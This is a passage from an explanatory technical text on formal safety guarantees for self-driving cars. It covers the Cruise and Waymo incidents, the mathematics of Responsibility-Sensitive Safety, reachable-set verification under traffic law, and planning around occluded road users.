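Both impacts count as harm by action. The Nissan's driver started the sequence, but the Cruise car drove into the woman, and another physically possible trajectory would have spared her some or all of the injuries from that collision. It is less clear how much of the harm the car could have avoided. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent also concluded that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before she landed in the lane. Exponent thought a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

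Koopman gives more weight to the car's earlier behavior. While the woman was crossing the car's lane, the car kept accelerating, from about 9 to 22 km/h, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. It then tracked her and the Nissan on paths that would meet, but did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

Passive safety would have ruled out the first impact only if the planner had assumed that a pedestrian could move much faster than walking pace. The woman was moving at about 1 metre per second when the Nissan hit her at almost 10. An assumption that she could move only at walking pace would have become false as soon as the Nissan threw her forward. If the planner had instead assumed that every nearby object could move as fast as a car, it would have had to approach the crossing much more slowly.

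The car dragged the woman when its world model did not include her. If it had, the planner could not have moved the car, because passive safety requires clear space around any moving vehicle. The remedy is to treat the space under and immediately around a car as unobserved after any impact, just like the strip behind a parked van. The car then may not move until someone has checked that space.

Staying put would have posed little risk. Approaching drivers travelling at the speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) would have needed only about 42 metres to stop, even if they took 3 seconds to react in the dark, and they could probably have seen a stationary car from that far away on a lit city street. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistants is justified after any detected collision,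 even though the stopped car blocks traffic.

Cruise's eventual fix did roughly this. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation, the company recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. Cruise stated that the updated car would have remained stationary in the October crash. The company stopped operating before the case closed in January 2025, so the new behaviour has no long record on the road.

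The people supervising the car also failed to act that evening. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote assistants knew that someone was hurt. A bystander called them. No guarantee about the car's motion could have ruled out this failure, because the supervisors were responsible for calling.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

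On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the problem to a backlog of requests to remote workers. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe, and so many cars did this at once that some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

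If remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes. These figures are invented, but a queue will grow in any system where requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

Soon after the event, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the power cut might have disrupted wireless links, leaving the cars without help, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that the industry manages its queues of requests badly, and Waymo's account supports this explanation most directly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cellular networks failed too, so lost connections may have contributed. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests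 in the order they arrive may not clear a street.

These accounts describe delay, which falls outside the definition of harm used here because that definition concerns injury. By the same test, though, the stalled cars caused delay through both action and inaction. A car that drove into a junction and stopped there helped to block it by moving into it, and then failed to clear the way when it could have moved off. A car that was already waiting at the line and never set off contributed mostly through inaction.

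All of these cars could have been passively safe, and most were probably passively friendly too, since traffic in a jam moves slowly and has room to stop. They lacked liveness, a guarantee of eventually getting through. A proof of liveness for a robotaxi would need a limit on how long each step can take, so it fails if one step is to wait for a person's answer and nothing limits the wait. An engineer could fix the proof by letting the car proceed after a set time, or by requiring it to move to the kerb, but each fallback would need its own safety proof.

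To reduce the waiting, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would revise its emergency procedures. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. Reducing them will leave fewer cars stranded but give people fewer chances to catch mistakes. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars handle most dark signals well, but it is difficult to judge how much safety the human checks added without knowing how many crossings involved one.

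### Blocking an ambulance

Waymo's spokesperson said the company suspended its service during the power cut partly to keep access clear for emergency crews, Mission Local (2025) reported. According to Koopman, Cruise's repeated interference with emergency responders had caused tension with the city before the October 2023 crash. He thinks a backup driver in each car would have prevented or shortened many of these incidents.

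A stopped car can harm someone without a collision by blocking the road. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a narrow street and an ambulance comes up behind it at 14 m/s. The ambulance driver sees the car in time and stops within 35 metres, so the robotaxi satisfies passive friendly safety. But the ambulance can't get past, and the patient at the end of the street waits ten minutes longer and suffers a worse injury because of the delay.

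If the robotaxi drove into the street and stopped there for no good reason, this is harm by action. If it was standing lawfully at the kerb and the ambulance needed it to move because another vehicle had blocked the rest of the road, this is harm through inaction, because the robotaxi only stayed where it was.

Ruling out either case would require a different kind of property, about whether others can reach their destination. For example, a stopped vehicle might have to leave a lane wide enough for an ambulance, or be able to clear the lane within, say, 30 seconds of a request. The planner could check the width itself. Meeting the time limit would depend on working sensors, a free place to move to and perhaps a remote worker, and all three may be missing in a disaster. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. Smith and his colleague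 Matt Wansley have therefore called for emergency plans that assume lost communications and overwhelmed staff.

Pressure to keep streets clear can also make a car move when it should not. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the design that made Cruise's car pull over so soon after the impact. An engineer could program the car to stay where it is after a collision until someone has checked underneath, but to clear the lane if it has merely lost its way. Even these rules conflict if the car hits someone on a level crossing, because staying exposes everyone there to a train that may need 880 metres to stop, while moving may drag the person under the wheels.

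## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a guarantee of not being at fault

Suppose two cars are driving one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the follower can count on braking at 4 m/s². To be passively safe, the follower must stay 150 metres back, even before any allowance for response time, in case the car ahead turns round and drives at it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, requires about 43 metres because it lets the follower assume that the car ahead will behave reasonably. Its guarantee is weaker: a vehicle will never be responsible for a collision, but it may not be at rest in every one.

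Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. The duty requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others, and custom and court decisions gradually settle what "reasonable" means. A driver who prepared for the very worst from everyone could not drive at all, so drivers prepare for a reasonable worst case. RSS expresses that worst case in numbers. The resulting rules must match how people understand the duty, allow engineers to prove that a car complies, and leave the car able to drive in traffic. A rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust would be careful, but the car would make little progress.

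Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubted that road testing could replace a proof. They wanted a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving, a thousand times lower than their figure for human drivers. They calculated that demonstrating this rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the test would have to start over after any change to the planning software.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

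1. Keep far enough back never to run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not move into someone's path when they are too close to respond safely.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to yield it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see everything.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without starting a different one.

The last two, on hidden road users and on crashes that others start, need arguments of their own.

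### The safe following distance

The follower must be able to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. Let *v*r be the follower's speed and *v*f the front car's speed. The follower takes up to ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates throughout that time at its maximum rate, *a*. It then brakes at *b*r or more, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*f.

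During the response time the follower travels *v*rρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*r + *a*ρ. From that speed it needs a further (*v*r + *a*ρ)²/2*b*r to stop. The front car stops within *v*f²/2*b*f. The gap has to cover the difference:

*d* = *v*rρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*r + *a*ρ)²/2*b*r − *v*f²/2*b*f,

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the two cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start. The follower travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 43 metres, slightly more than the usual two-second gap. If the front car could stop instantly, for example by hitting a bridge pillar, the follower would need all 68 metres.

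The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, and Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains why they cannot touch earlier, while both are still moving. In the worst case the front car brakes harder than the follower, so once the follower is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when the follower has stopped, so only those two moments need checking.

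This reasoning requires *b*r to be smaller than *b*f. Suppose instead that a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, their stopping distances differ by only 6.25 metres, but the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres before their speeds match. With a gap of 10 metres the cars would collide, even though that gap is safe according to the formula. An engineer whose car has excellent brakes therefore cannot use their full strength in this formula, unless the model also assumes that the front car can brake even harder.

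RSS also requires the front car to brake no harder than *b*f. This settles who was responsible in the earlier example, which passive safety left open. A car at 10 m/s braked at 6 m/s², and a van 10 metres behind hit it because the van's driver took 1.5 seconds to react. She travelled 15 metres in that time, so 10 metres was too close under any values the formula permits. Under RSS she is responsible, and the car complied because it braked within its limit of 8 m/s².

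### Sideways distance and cutting in

Cars in neighbouring lanes also need a safe distance between them. RSS assumes that both accelerate sideways towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is moving towards the other. The distance is safe if a small margin remains at the end. The model ignores small wobbles because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

Suppose the response time is again half a second, sideways acceleration and braking are both 1 m/s², and the margin is 10 centimetres. Two cars keeping to their lanes need 60 centimetres between them. Under RSS, oncoming cars three metres apart sideways can therefore pass at normal speed, whereas passive safety required a car to slow almost to a halt in the same situation.

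A situation is dangerous only if the distance between two cars is unsafe both lengthways and sideways, since they cannot collide otherwise. The moment it becomes dangerous is called the danger threshold. The required action, called the proper response, depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car was already behind another in the same lane and came too close, the follower must brake. If the cars were side by side and one drifted over, they must stop moving towards each other sideways.

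RSS encodes the rule about cutting in by making responsibility depend on the lengthways distance between the cars. Suppose a car moves into the lane 15 metres ahead of another, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The lengthways distance was already unsafe, so the danger begins with the sideways movement, and the car cutting in has to stop moving sideways. If it instead changes lanes 50 metres ahead, the lengthways distance is safe throughout. It is then treated as an ordinary front car, and the driver behind is responsible for keeping the gap.

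The boxed-in car from earlier would need 2.1 metres of sideways room if a distracted driver drifted towards it at 1 m/s, but it has only one metre. Its proper response is to stay in its lane. If the other driver keeps drifting, the cars collide, and the other driver is responsible.

### Who goes first

Where routes cross, "sideways" has no clear meaning, because a car waiting on a side road points straight at the main road, so RSS gives one route priority instead. As long as the car without priority can still stop before entering the other route, the situation is safe and the car with priority may drive normally.

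Under RSS, a driver with priority must still avoid a collision if possible. If a car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light who has room to stop must do so. The same duty applies towards a pedestrian who crosses against a signal. Suppose the woman with the phone is waiting at a red pedestrian signal, and a car approaches at 30 km/h. With the values used above, it needs about 17 metres to stop. The car must brake if she steps out 20 metres ahead, but if she steps out five metres ahead, it cannot stop in time, and under RSS it is not responsible for hitting her.

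On a residential street the pedestrian has priority, but RSS also limits how she may use it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing on the road who can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², with a half-second response time. She could move up to 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. The conservative model gave the same pedestrian a three-metre disc after one second. RSS needs less room because it assumes that she will notice the car and stop, which may not hold if she is looking at her phone.

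### The inductive proof

The proof for a single lane follows one car from the moment it first sets off. Cars never reverse in this version.

- A car may not set off in a dangerous situation, so when it starts moving, its distance to the car ahead is safe.
- Suppose the distance is safe at some later time. If it never becomes unsafe, there is no collision, because two cars must pass through unsafe distances before they touch.
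- If it does become unsafe, the follower makes the proper response from the danger threshold onwards. The safe distance was defined so that this response ends without a collision.
- The response continues until the distance is safe again or the follower has stopped. A stopped follower may not move off until the distance is safe, and the argument then starts again.

So the follower never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead keeps to its braking limit.

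The planner runs this check separately for each nearby car. Each check gives an upper limit on the vehicle's acceleration. The planner obeys the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others, so the limits cannot conflict.

This convenience limits how the rules address harm through inaction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider also requiring a front car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. They reject the idea because the same car might have to brake for a vehicle ahead, and the two requirements would conflict. A planner could still resolve the conflict by considering all the vehicles together, but that takes more computation and a different kind of proof. The basic rules therefore require nothing of the car at the red light when the truck comes up behind it, partly because a duty to get out of the way would break the proof.

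If every road user complies with RSS, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". Universal passive safety would also prevent all collisions, but only with gaps that no motorway could accommodate. Under RSS, traffic could still flow much as it does now, but every driver and pedestrian would have to respond within ρ seconds every time.

### What "responsible" means

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. A compliant car is therefore never responsible, by definition. The theorem adds the more useful result that when two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them has broken the rules.

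Under RSS, a car can cause harm without being responsible for it. The car that hits the woman five metres after she steps out has harmed her by action, as defined earlier, because it drove into her and would have missed her if it had approached more slowly. The car that braked in front of the van also caused harm by action, but RSS holds neither car responsible.

A road user can also cause a crash without being in it. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind, whose driver could not see the obstacle, hits it. The following driver had kept a distance that was safe behind a moving car, and was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a safe distance. The driver ahead was not, but avoided the collision by swerving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether that driver can be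 blamed.

Fault under RSS is closer to breaking a rule, but the rules are those of RSS rather than the traffic code. A speeding driver complies with the RSS rule on following distance if they keep the longer gap that their speed requires. A driver with a green light is responsible under RSS if they could have stopped for a car stuck in the junction but did not.

Responsibility under RSS is a poor match for blame. A driver who has a seizure and fails to brake is responsible, though hardly anyone would blame him. A driver who brakes at 7 m/s² just to frighten a tailgater is within the limit of 8 m/s², so he is not responsible for the crash that follows. Early terminology made the two easy to confuse. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), one of the first attempts to formalise the model, uses the term "blame time".

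Hasuo argues that RSS can help settle liability, because whoever broke its principles is liable and a manufacturer whose car respected them is not. He also points out that although mathematicians can prove that a car that obeys the formulas avoids collisions under the stated assumptions, they cannot prove that obeying the formulas amounts to acting responsibly. That step is informal because the five rules are written in ordinary language.

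### Who chooses the numbers

The proof works for any braking limit with *b*f above *b*r, but the required following distance depends heavily on the limit chosen. With the other values unchanged, a follower at 20 m/s needs 28 metres if it assumes the front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s², and 43 metres if it assumes 8. According to a presentation by IEEE (2022), German rules let an automated vehicle assume a maximum of 10 m/s², which gives 48 metres. A manufacturer could pick 5, follow closely and still have a valid proof that its car is never responsible. Many cars can brake much harder than 5 m/s² on a dry road, so the follower's passengers would be in more danger than the proof suggests.

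Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that the numbers are a convention and want regulators to set them. In a more recent account of its methods, Mobileye compares this to setting speed limits, which already determine how much risk society accepts in exchange for getting around. The comparison is fair, and a written number is easier to dispute than a driver's habit. But this argument supports public numbers, and is no longer convincing if each company chooses its own.

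Other road users may break the assumptions, whoever sets them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than *b*f, the proof fails and the cars may collide. Hasuo likewise calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to end accidents. Under RSS, someone else is then responsible, which may satisfy a court but does not protect the passenger. Assuming a larger *b*f protects the passenger but requires a longer gap.

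At 30 m/s, the example values require a gap of 83 metres, nearly three seconds' driving, and in dense traffic other drivers will often move into a space that size. Values suited to an automated car shorten the gap somewhat. One published set that Hasuo cites, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², reduces it from 43 to 34 metres at 20 m/s. He also mentions an extension that allows swerving as well as braking, so the car can safely drive closer.

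*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) found that variable and uncertain road conditions make it hard to keep the guarantee without making the car too cautious to be useful. For example, the follower may be on a wet patch where it can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is on dry asphalt and can brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance at 20 m/s is then about 101 metres, which is far too long to keep on every dry day. The paper proposes that the car select a narrower set of operating conditions to match the road it is on, but it can select the wrong set.

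All these distances also depend on measurements. If the follower overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, it calculates a safe distance of 38 metres when it needs 43. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* notes that the formula assumes observation without delay, and defines a stricter kind of safety that tolerates small errors. Mobileye measures its perception system by the average time between failures, and reserves the target of "zero events" for the driving decisions that RSS governs. Separating the two is a sensible way to organise the engineering, but even perfect driving decisions do not protect a pedestrian whom the cameras miss.

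### Checking the proofs by computer

The original proofs were written by hand, and such proofs often contain small errors that go unnoticed. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, rebuilt the lengthways part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. They proved that the safe distance prevents collisions, both for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on. They also proved that at any shorter distance some permitted behaviour leads to a crash, so the 43 metres is the minimum under the assumptions.

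Strauss and Mitsch then translated the verified model into Python code and used monitors derived from the proof to test controllers in simulation. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started the proper response. The monitor flagged the error at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash. Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways rules for future work. The lengthways proof stays simple because a car must stop before it can reverse, but a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without pausing.

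Other researchers have extended the model to situations that the first proofs covered only in outline. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents a framework for proving that a control strategy is safe at intersections. In experiments, a condition derived with this framework was safe, as had been proved, and not overly cautious.

RSS also has to work with planners that nobody can verify directly. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes it as a contract imposed on a vehicle whose inner workings are not part of the proof. Hasuo recommends letting a complex controller, such as a neural network, drive while the RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a decision module hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. This arrangement still helps if the list of rules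 is incomplete, which is likely given the number of driving situations. The rules provide protection in the situations they cover, and the complex controller handles the others as well as it can.

A car can avoid every collision and still fail to get off the road in an emergency. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) studies a car that must cross a lane of traffic and stop at a fixed place on the shoulder. If the car considers only its distance from the car ahead, it can end up trapped in its lane. An extension called goal-aware RSS works backwards from the stopping place to derive what must be true before each manoeuvre. Before the last manoeuvre, a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² must be at least 50 metres from the stopping place.

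Kobayashi and colleagues used Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a coarse model and prove that each added detail is consistent with it. They worked out that the decision module must take over as soon as full acceleration over the next two control cycles might leave too little room to stop. The model assumes that the surrounding cars hold a constant speed, so the result is far from a guarantee for a real motorway.

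*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle, where any communication delay adds to the response time ρ. If ρ rises from half a second to one second, the safe distance at 20 m/s grows from 43 to 63 metres.

### From a formal model to a list of assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped that industry and regulators would adopt a common safety model. The nearest result is the standard IEEE 2846, and the change in its title shows how far the aim shifted. The working group began with the title "Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making", but the standard published in April 2022 is about "assumptions in safety-related models".

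The standard lists what developers must consider about other road users in a set of common situations. When a car follows another vehicle, for instance, developers must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle brakes. The 2022 presentation gives this limit as a symbol, without a number, and states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria. Proper responses, and the distinction between the road user who initiates a conflict and the one who responds, remain only as examples of attributes a model may have. Developers can therefore comply with the standard without using RSS.

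A companion review of 30 technical documents shows why the group may have hesitated to set specific values. The pedestrian speeds it collected range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is about as fast as any human has ever sprinted. A car that allowed for the maximum speed everywhere would have to drive very slowly through towns.

Jack Weast stepped down as the group's chair in the spring of 2022 when he took a new post at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo replaced him, as IEEE reported that June. The group has since added guidance on choosing values and an amendment covering more situations and road users. By May 2026, its eight voting members included Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye, according to IEEE (2026). The official scope on the group's page, IEEE's *WG*, excludes errors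 of perception and prediction and any guarantee that the whole system is safe.

### Use and testing in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye describes RSS as the basis of its vehicles' driving policy. The best-known is the Volkswagen ID. Buzz, an electric van that Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA is preparing for driverless service. According to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*, Volkswagen tested it in Munich and in Austin, Texas, and Uber planned to use it in Los Angeles from 2026. In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) reported that its system accounted for more than 60% of the valid German permits for testing vehicles at level 4, where the car needs no human to take over. The permits are evidence that RSS is in practical use, but not of how often its assumptions hold in traffic.

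Researchers also use RSS to judge other systems. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous manoeuvres by one car and assesses whether the car under test should have avoided a crash. It keeps the attacking car's path fixed and replaces the tested car's reaction with that of a reference driver. The main reference is a model that brakes by degrees, which is closer to how drivers brake than a switch between safe and unsafe. RSS is one of two additional checks. Responsibility under this method depends on whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash, not just on whether someone broke a rule.

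In May 2026, Mobileye announced that the German certification body TÜV SÜD had completed a year-long review of Mobileye's safety management system and, in March, recommended it as meeting European requirements. The auditors examined the company's processes, policies and division of safety responsibilities. The announcement does not mention RSS, and an audit of this kind cannot show whether 43 metres is enough.

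## Reachable sets and road users the sensors cannot see

RSS requires someone to choose a few numbers, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. An engineer can instead take the assumptions from traffic law, which already limits how people may drive, cycle and walk. A car has legal safety if it never causes a collision while everyone else obeys the traffic rules, whichever permitted movements they choose.

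Unlike a passively safe car, a legally safe one can pass oncoming vehicles at normal speed, because the law forbids their drivers from swerving into its path. It still has to allow for an emergency stop by the car ahead, because that is lawful.

### From traffic rules to predictions

*Highly Automated Driving on Highways based on Legal Safety* (Vanholme, 2012) develops the idea for motorways, which have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The thesis sets out ten rules that condense the relevant parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 United Nations treaty on which most countries base their traffic law. Human drivers already use such rules to anticipate one another, with little communication beyond brake lights and indicators. Vanholme argued that an automated car could do the same without other vehicles needing transmitters.

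Traffic rules were stricter than the industry's standard tests for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. In those tests, the front car slowed down at 2.5 m/s², but traffic rules require a driver to cope with an emergency stop, at about 8 m/s². From 30 m/s, the front car takes 180 metres to stop in the test but only 56 metres in an emergency, so a system could pass the test and still hit a car that makes an emergency stop.

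Vanholme's planner tracks up to eight surrounding vehicles. For each one, it predicts two extreme trajectories and treats everything between them as possibly occupied. It normally assumes that a vehicle in the next lane will stay there but may use the lane's full width. If that vehicle signals or partly crosses the lane marking, the predicted area expands into the lane it may be entering. The planner also assumes that a vehicle behind the automated vehicle in the same lane will keep its distance. It does not assume that drivers obey speed limits, and predicts that an accelerating vehicle behind may exceed them.

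Vanholme considered weighing all possible movements by probability, but objected that this treats foreseeable and unforeseeable behaviour alike. A planner would then be trading its speed against a number of collisions, and nobody had established what number was acceptable. Under legal safety, the prediction either includes a movement or excludes it. This makes the guarantee easier to state, but much then depends on which movements are included.

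Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, replaced the pairs of extreme trajectories with reachable sets. They also computed a set for the automated car itself, because sensor noise and disturbances keep it from following its plan exactly. The plan is safe if the car's set never overlaps any other road user's. They tried this in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

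### Checking each plan before driving it

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, extended legal safety to urban traffic in general and demonstrated it in critical urban situations. Their method is a safety layer that an engineer can add to an existing planner. In each round of planning, it works as follows:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory.
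2. The safety layer computes the reachable set of every other road user, leaving out movements that the traffic rules forbid.
3. It searches for a fail-safe trajectory. This follows the intended trajectory for a short time, then branches off and brings the car to a safe state without entering any of those sets.
4. If it finds one, the car drives the first part of the intended trajectory. If it does not, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous round.

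Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's lane, and the planner proposes to pass it on the other side of the road. Until the car pulls out, its fail-safe trajectory is to stop behind the van. Once it is alongside, stopping would leave it facing oncoming traffic, so the only acceptable fallback is to finish the pass. If that takes four seconds, an oncoming car at the speed limit of 14 m/s (50 km/h) covers 56 metres in that time. The safety layer therefore lets the car pull out only if the oncoming lane is clear for more than 56 metres beyond the place where it will pull back in. If an oncoming car is 50 metres from that place, the safety layer rejects the manoeuvre however often the planner proposes it, and the car waits behind the van.

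The proof uses the same induction as for passive safety, but with fail-safe trajectories instead of stopping trajectories. Without restrictions, the reachable sets of other road users would eventually cover the whole road. But lawful drivers stop for a stationary car in front of them, so the calculation can end once the autonomous car reaches a state in which it can safely remain.

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, argues for checking plans while the car is driving, because every traffic situation is different and there would be too many to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones. A test centre has more time and bigger computers, but the car only has to check the situation it is in. It has to do so quickly. Pek noted that earlier methods were too slow for planners that produce 20 or more plans a second,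 which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each check. Many of those methods also had no alternative to offer when a plan failed.

A busy crossing requires more computation than an empty street because it contains many more road users. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, deal with this by first computing rough reachable sets, which are larger than the true ones, and refining them for as long as time permits. If time runs out, the car may reject a safe plan, but it will not accept an unsafe one, because a plan that avoids the larger set also avoids the true set inside it.

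### When someone breaks the law

The oncoming driver in the example might be driving at 20 m/s instead of 14. He would then cover 80 metres in four seconds, and the proof that the car can pass the van safely would no longer apply.

Vanholme divides traffic situations into those that are legal and safe, those that are not legal but safe, and those that are neither. Defensive driving is meant to make the second group as large as possible. For example, the planner allows for other drivers speeding, and it gives way to a slower vehicle that signals a lane change even when that vehicle ought to wait. But Vanholme does not want it to allow for everything. A car that had to expect any slower vehicle to change lanes suddenly without signalling could never overtake, and one that had to expect a group of drivers on the wrong side of the motorway could not drive there at all.

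In the situations that remain, the car makes an emergency stop to reduce the force of the crash. It does not break a traffic rule to avoid the crash, even if changing lanes would save its passengers and only force another driver to slow down. Vanholme chose this rule to keep questions of liability simple, and suggested that later versions might relax it. A passenger could reasonably object that a human driver would have changed lanes.

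The law is also an incomplete list of assumptions. It forbids speeding, but as Vanholme acknowledges, it does not specify which offences a careful driver must expect from others. An engineer who wants to allow for speeding on a 50 km/h road has to decide whether to plan for cars at 60 or 80 km/h. Legal safety therefore still requires engineers to choose some numbers, though fewer than RSS does.

### Phantoms at the edge of the view

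The reachable sets so far belong to road users the car has detected. Nyberg and colleagues cite a report by Apple that safety drivers had to take over its test cars 11 times in 2023 because something blocked the sensors' view. A planner can deal with hidden areas by assuming that they contain road users, which Vanholme calls phantoms. A phantom might be a stationary vehicle just beyond the visible stretch of road ahead, or a fast one approaching from behind in the lane the car is about to enter. The planner needs phantoms only on the edge of the visible area, as with Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi's robot.

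The simplest phantom stands still in the car's path at a distance *d*. The car must be able to stop before reaching it. If the car travels at speed *v*, takes ρ seconds to respond and brakes at *b*, it needs

*d* = *v*ρ + *v*²/2*b*.

Solving for the speed gives

*v* = *b*(√(ρ² + 2*d*/*b*) − ρ).

If a person might appear 12 metres ahead, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can drive at up to about 42 km/h and still stop in time. At 6 metres, the limit is about 28 km/h. A human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond could drive at only 23 km/h with 12 metres of view and the same braking. If the car is doing 42 km/h because it misjudged the distance, and the person appears at 6 metres, it covers more than half of those 6 metres before the brakes act and hits the person at about 35 km/h.

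On a bend or a hill, *d* is simply how far ahead the car can see. Beside a row of parked vehicles it is harder to define, because the nearest hidden spot is always right next to the car. A phantom that could jump from there into the car's path instantly would rule out any movement. The planner therefore limits how fast phantoms move and, as in the earlier example of a child behind a van, keeps the car slow enough to stop before one could reach its path. The same braking and response time give these speeds:

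| Distance from hiding place to the car's path | Child walks at 1.5 m/s | Child runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 11 km/h | 1 km/h |
| 2 metres | 30 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 3 metres | 49 km/h | 20 km/h |

A car can therefore drive faster if it moves over. When the planner allows for a running child, each extra metre of space lets the car drive almost 10 km/h faster. A narrow street with cars parked on both sides has no room for this, so a planner that allowed for running children everywhere would hold up traffic for the whole length of the street.

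The car can recover some speed by remembering what it has seen. Nyberg and colleagues use earlier observations to track where a hidden road user could be. Suppose the car saw a second ago that a gap between two vans was empty. If nobody moves faster than 3 m/s, anyone in the gap now must be within 3 metres of somewhere the car could not see at that moment.

### What the caution costs

Nyberg and colleagues tested three versions of a planner in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill. The car started at 14 m/s and had a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), while its view shrank from 50 metres to 15.

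The first version plans only for the vehicles it can see. It stays close to its target speed, and when a stationary vehicle appears beyond the crest, it cannot stop in time. The second version adds a safety filter that checks each plan against possible hidden vehicles. For two seconds the filter changes nothing, and then it makes the car brake hard, whether or not there is anything beyond the crest. If the road is clear, the car accelerates rapidly until the filter intervenes again. This satisfies the safety condition, but a driver following close behind would have to react to an emergency stop even when the road ahead is empty.

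The third version accounts for hidden vehicles when choosing a trajectory. Each candidate must avoid visible road users if they behave as predicted, and it must end where the car still has a fallback that avoids a collision whatever visible or hidden road users do within the assumed limits. Among the candidates that meet both conditions, the planner picks the one that is best if nobody appears. The car slows down gently before the crest, the filter never has to intervene, and the car still stops in time if a stationary vehicle is hidden behind the crest.

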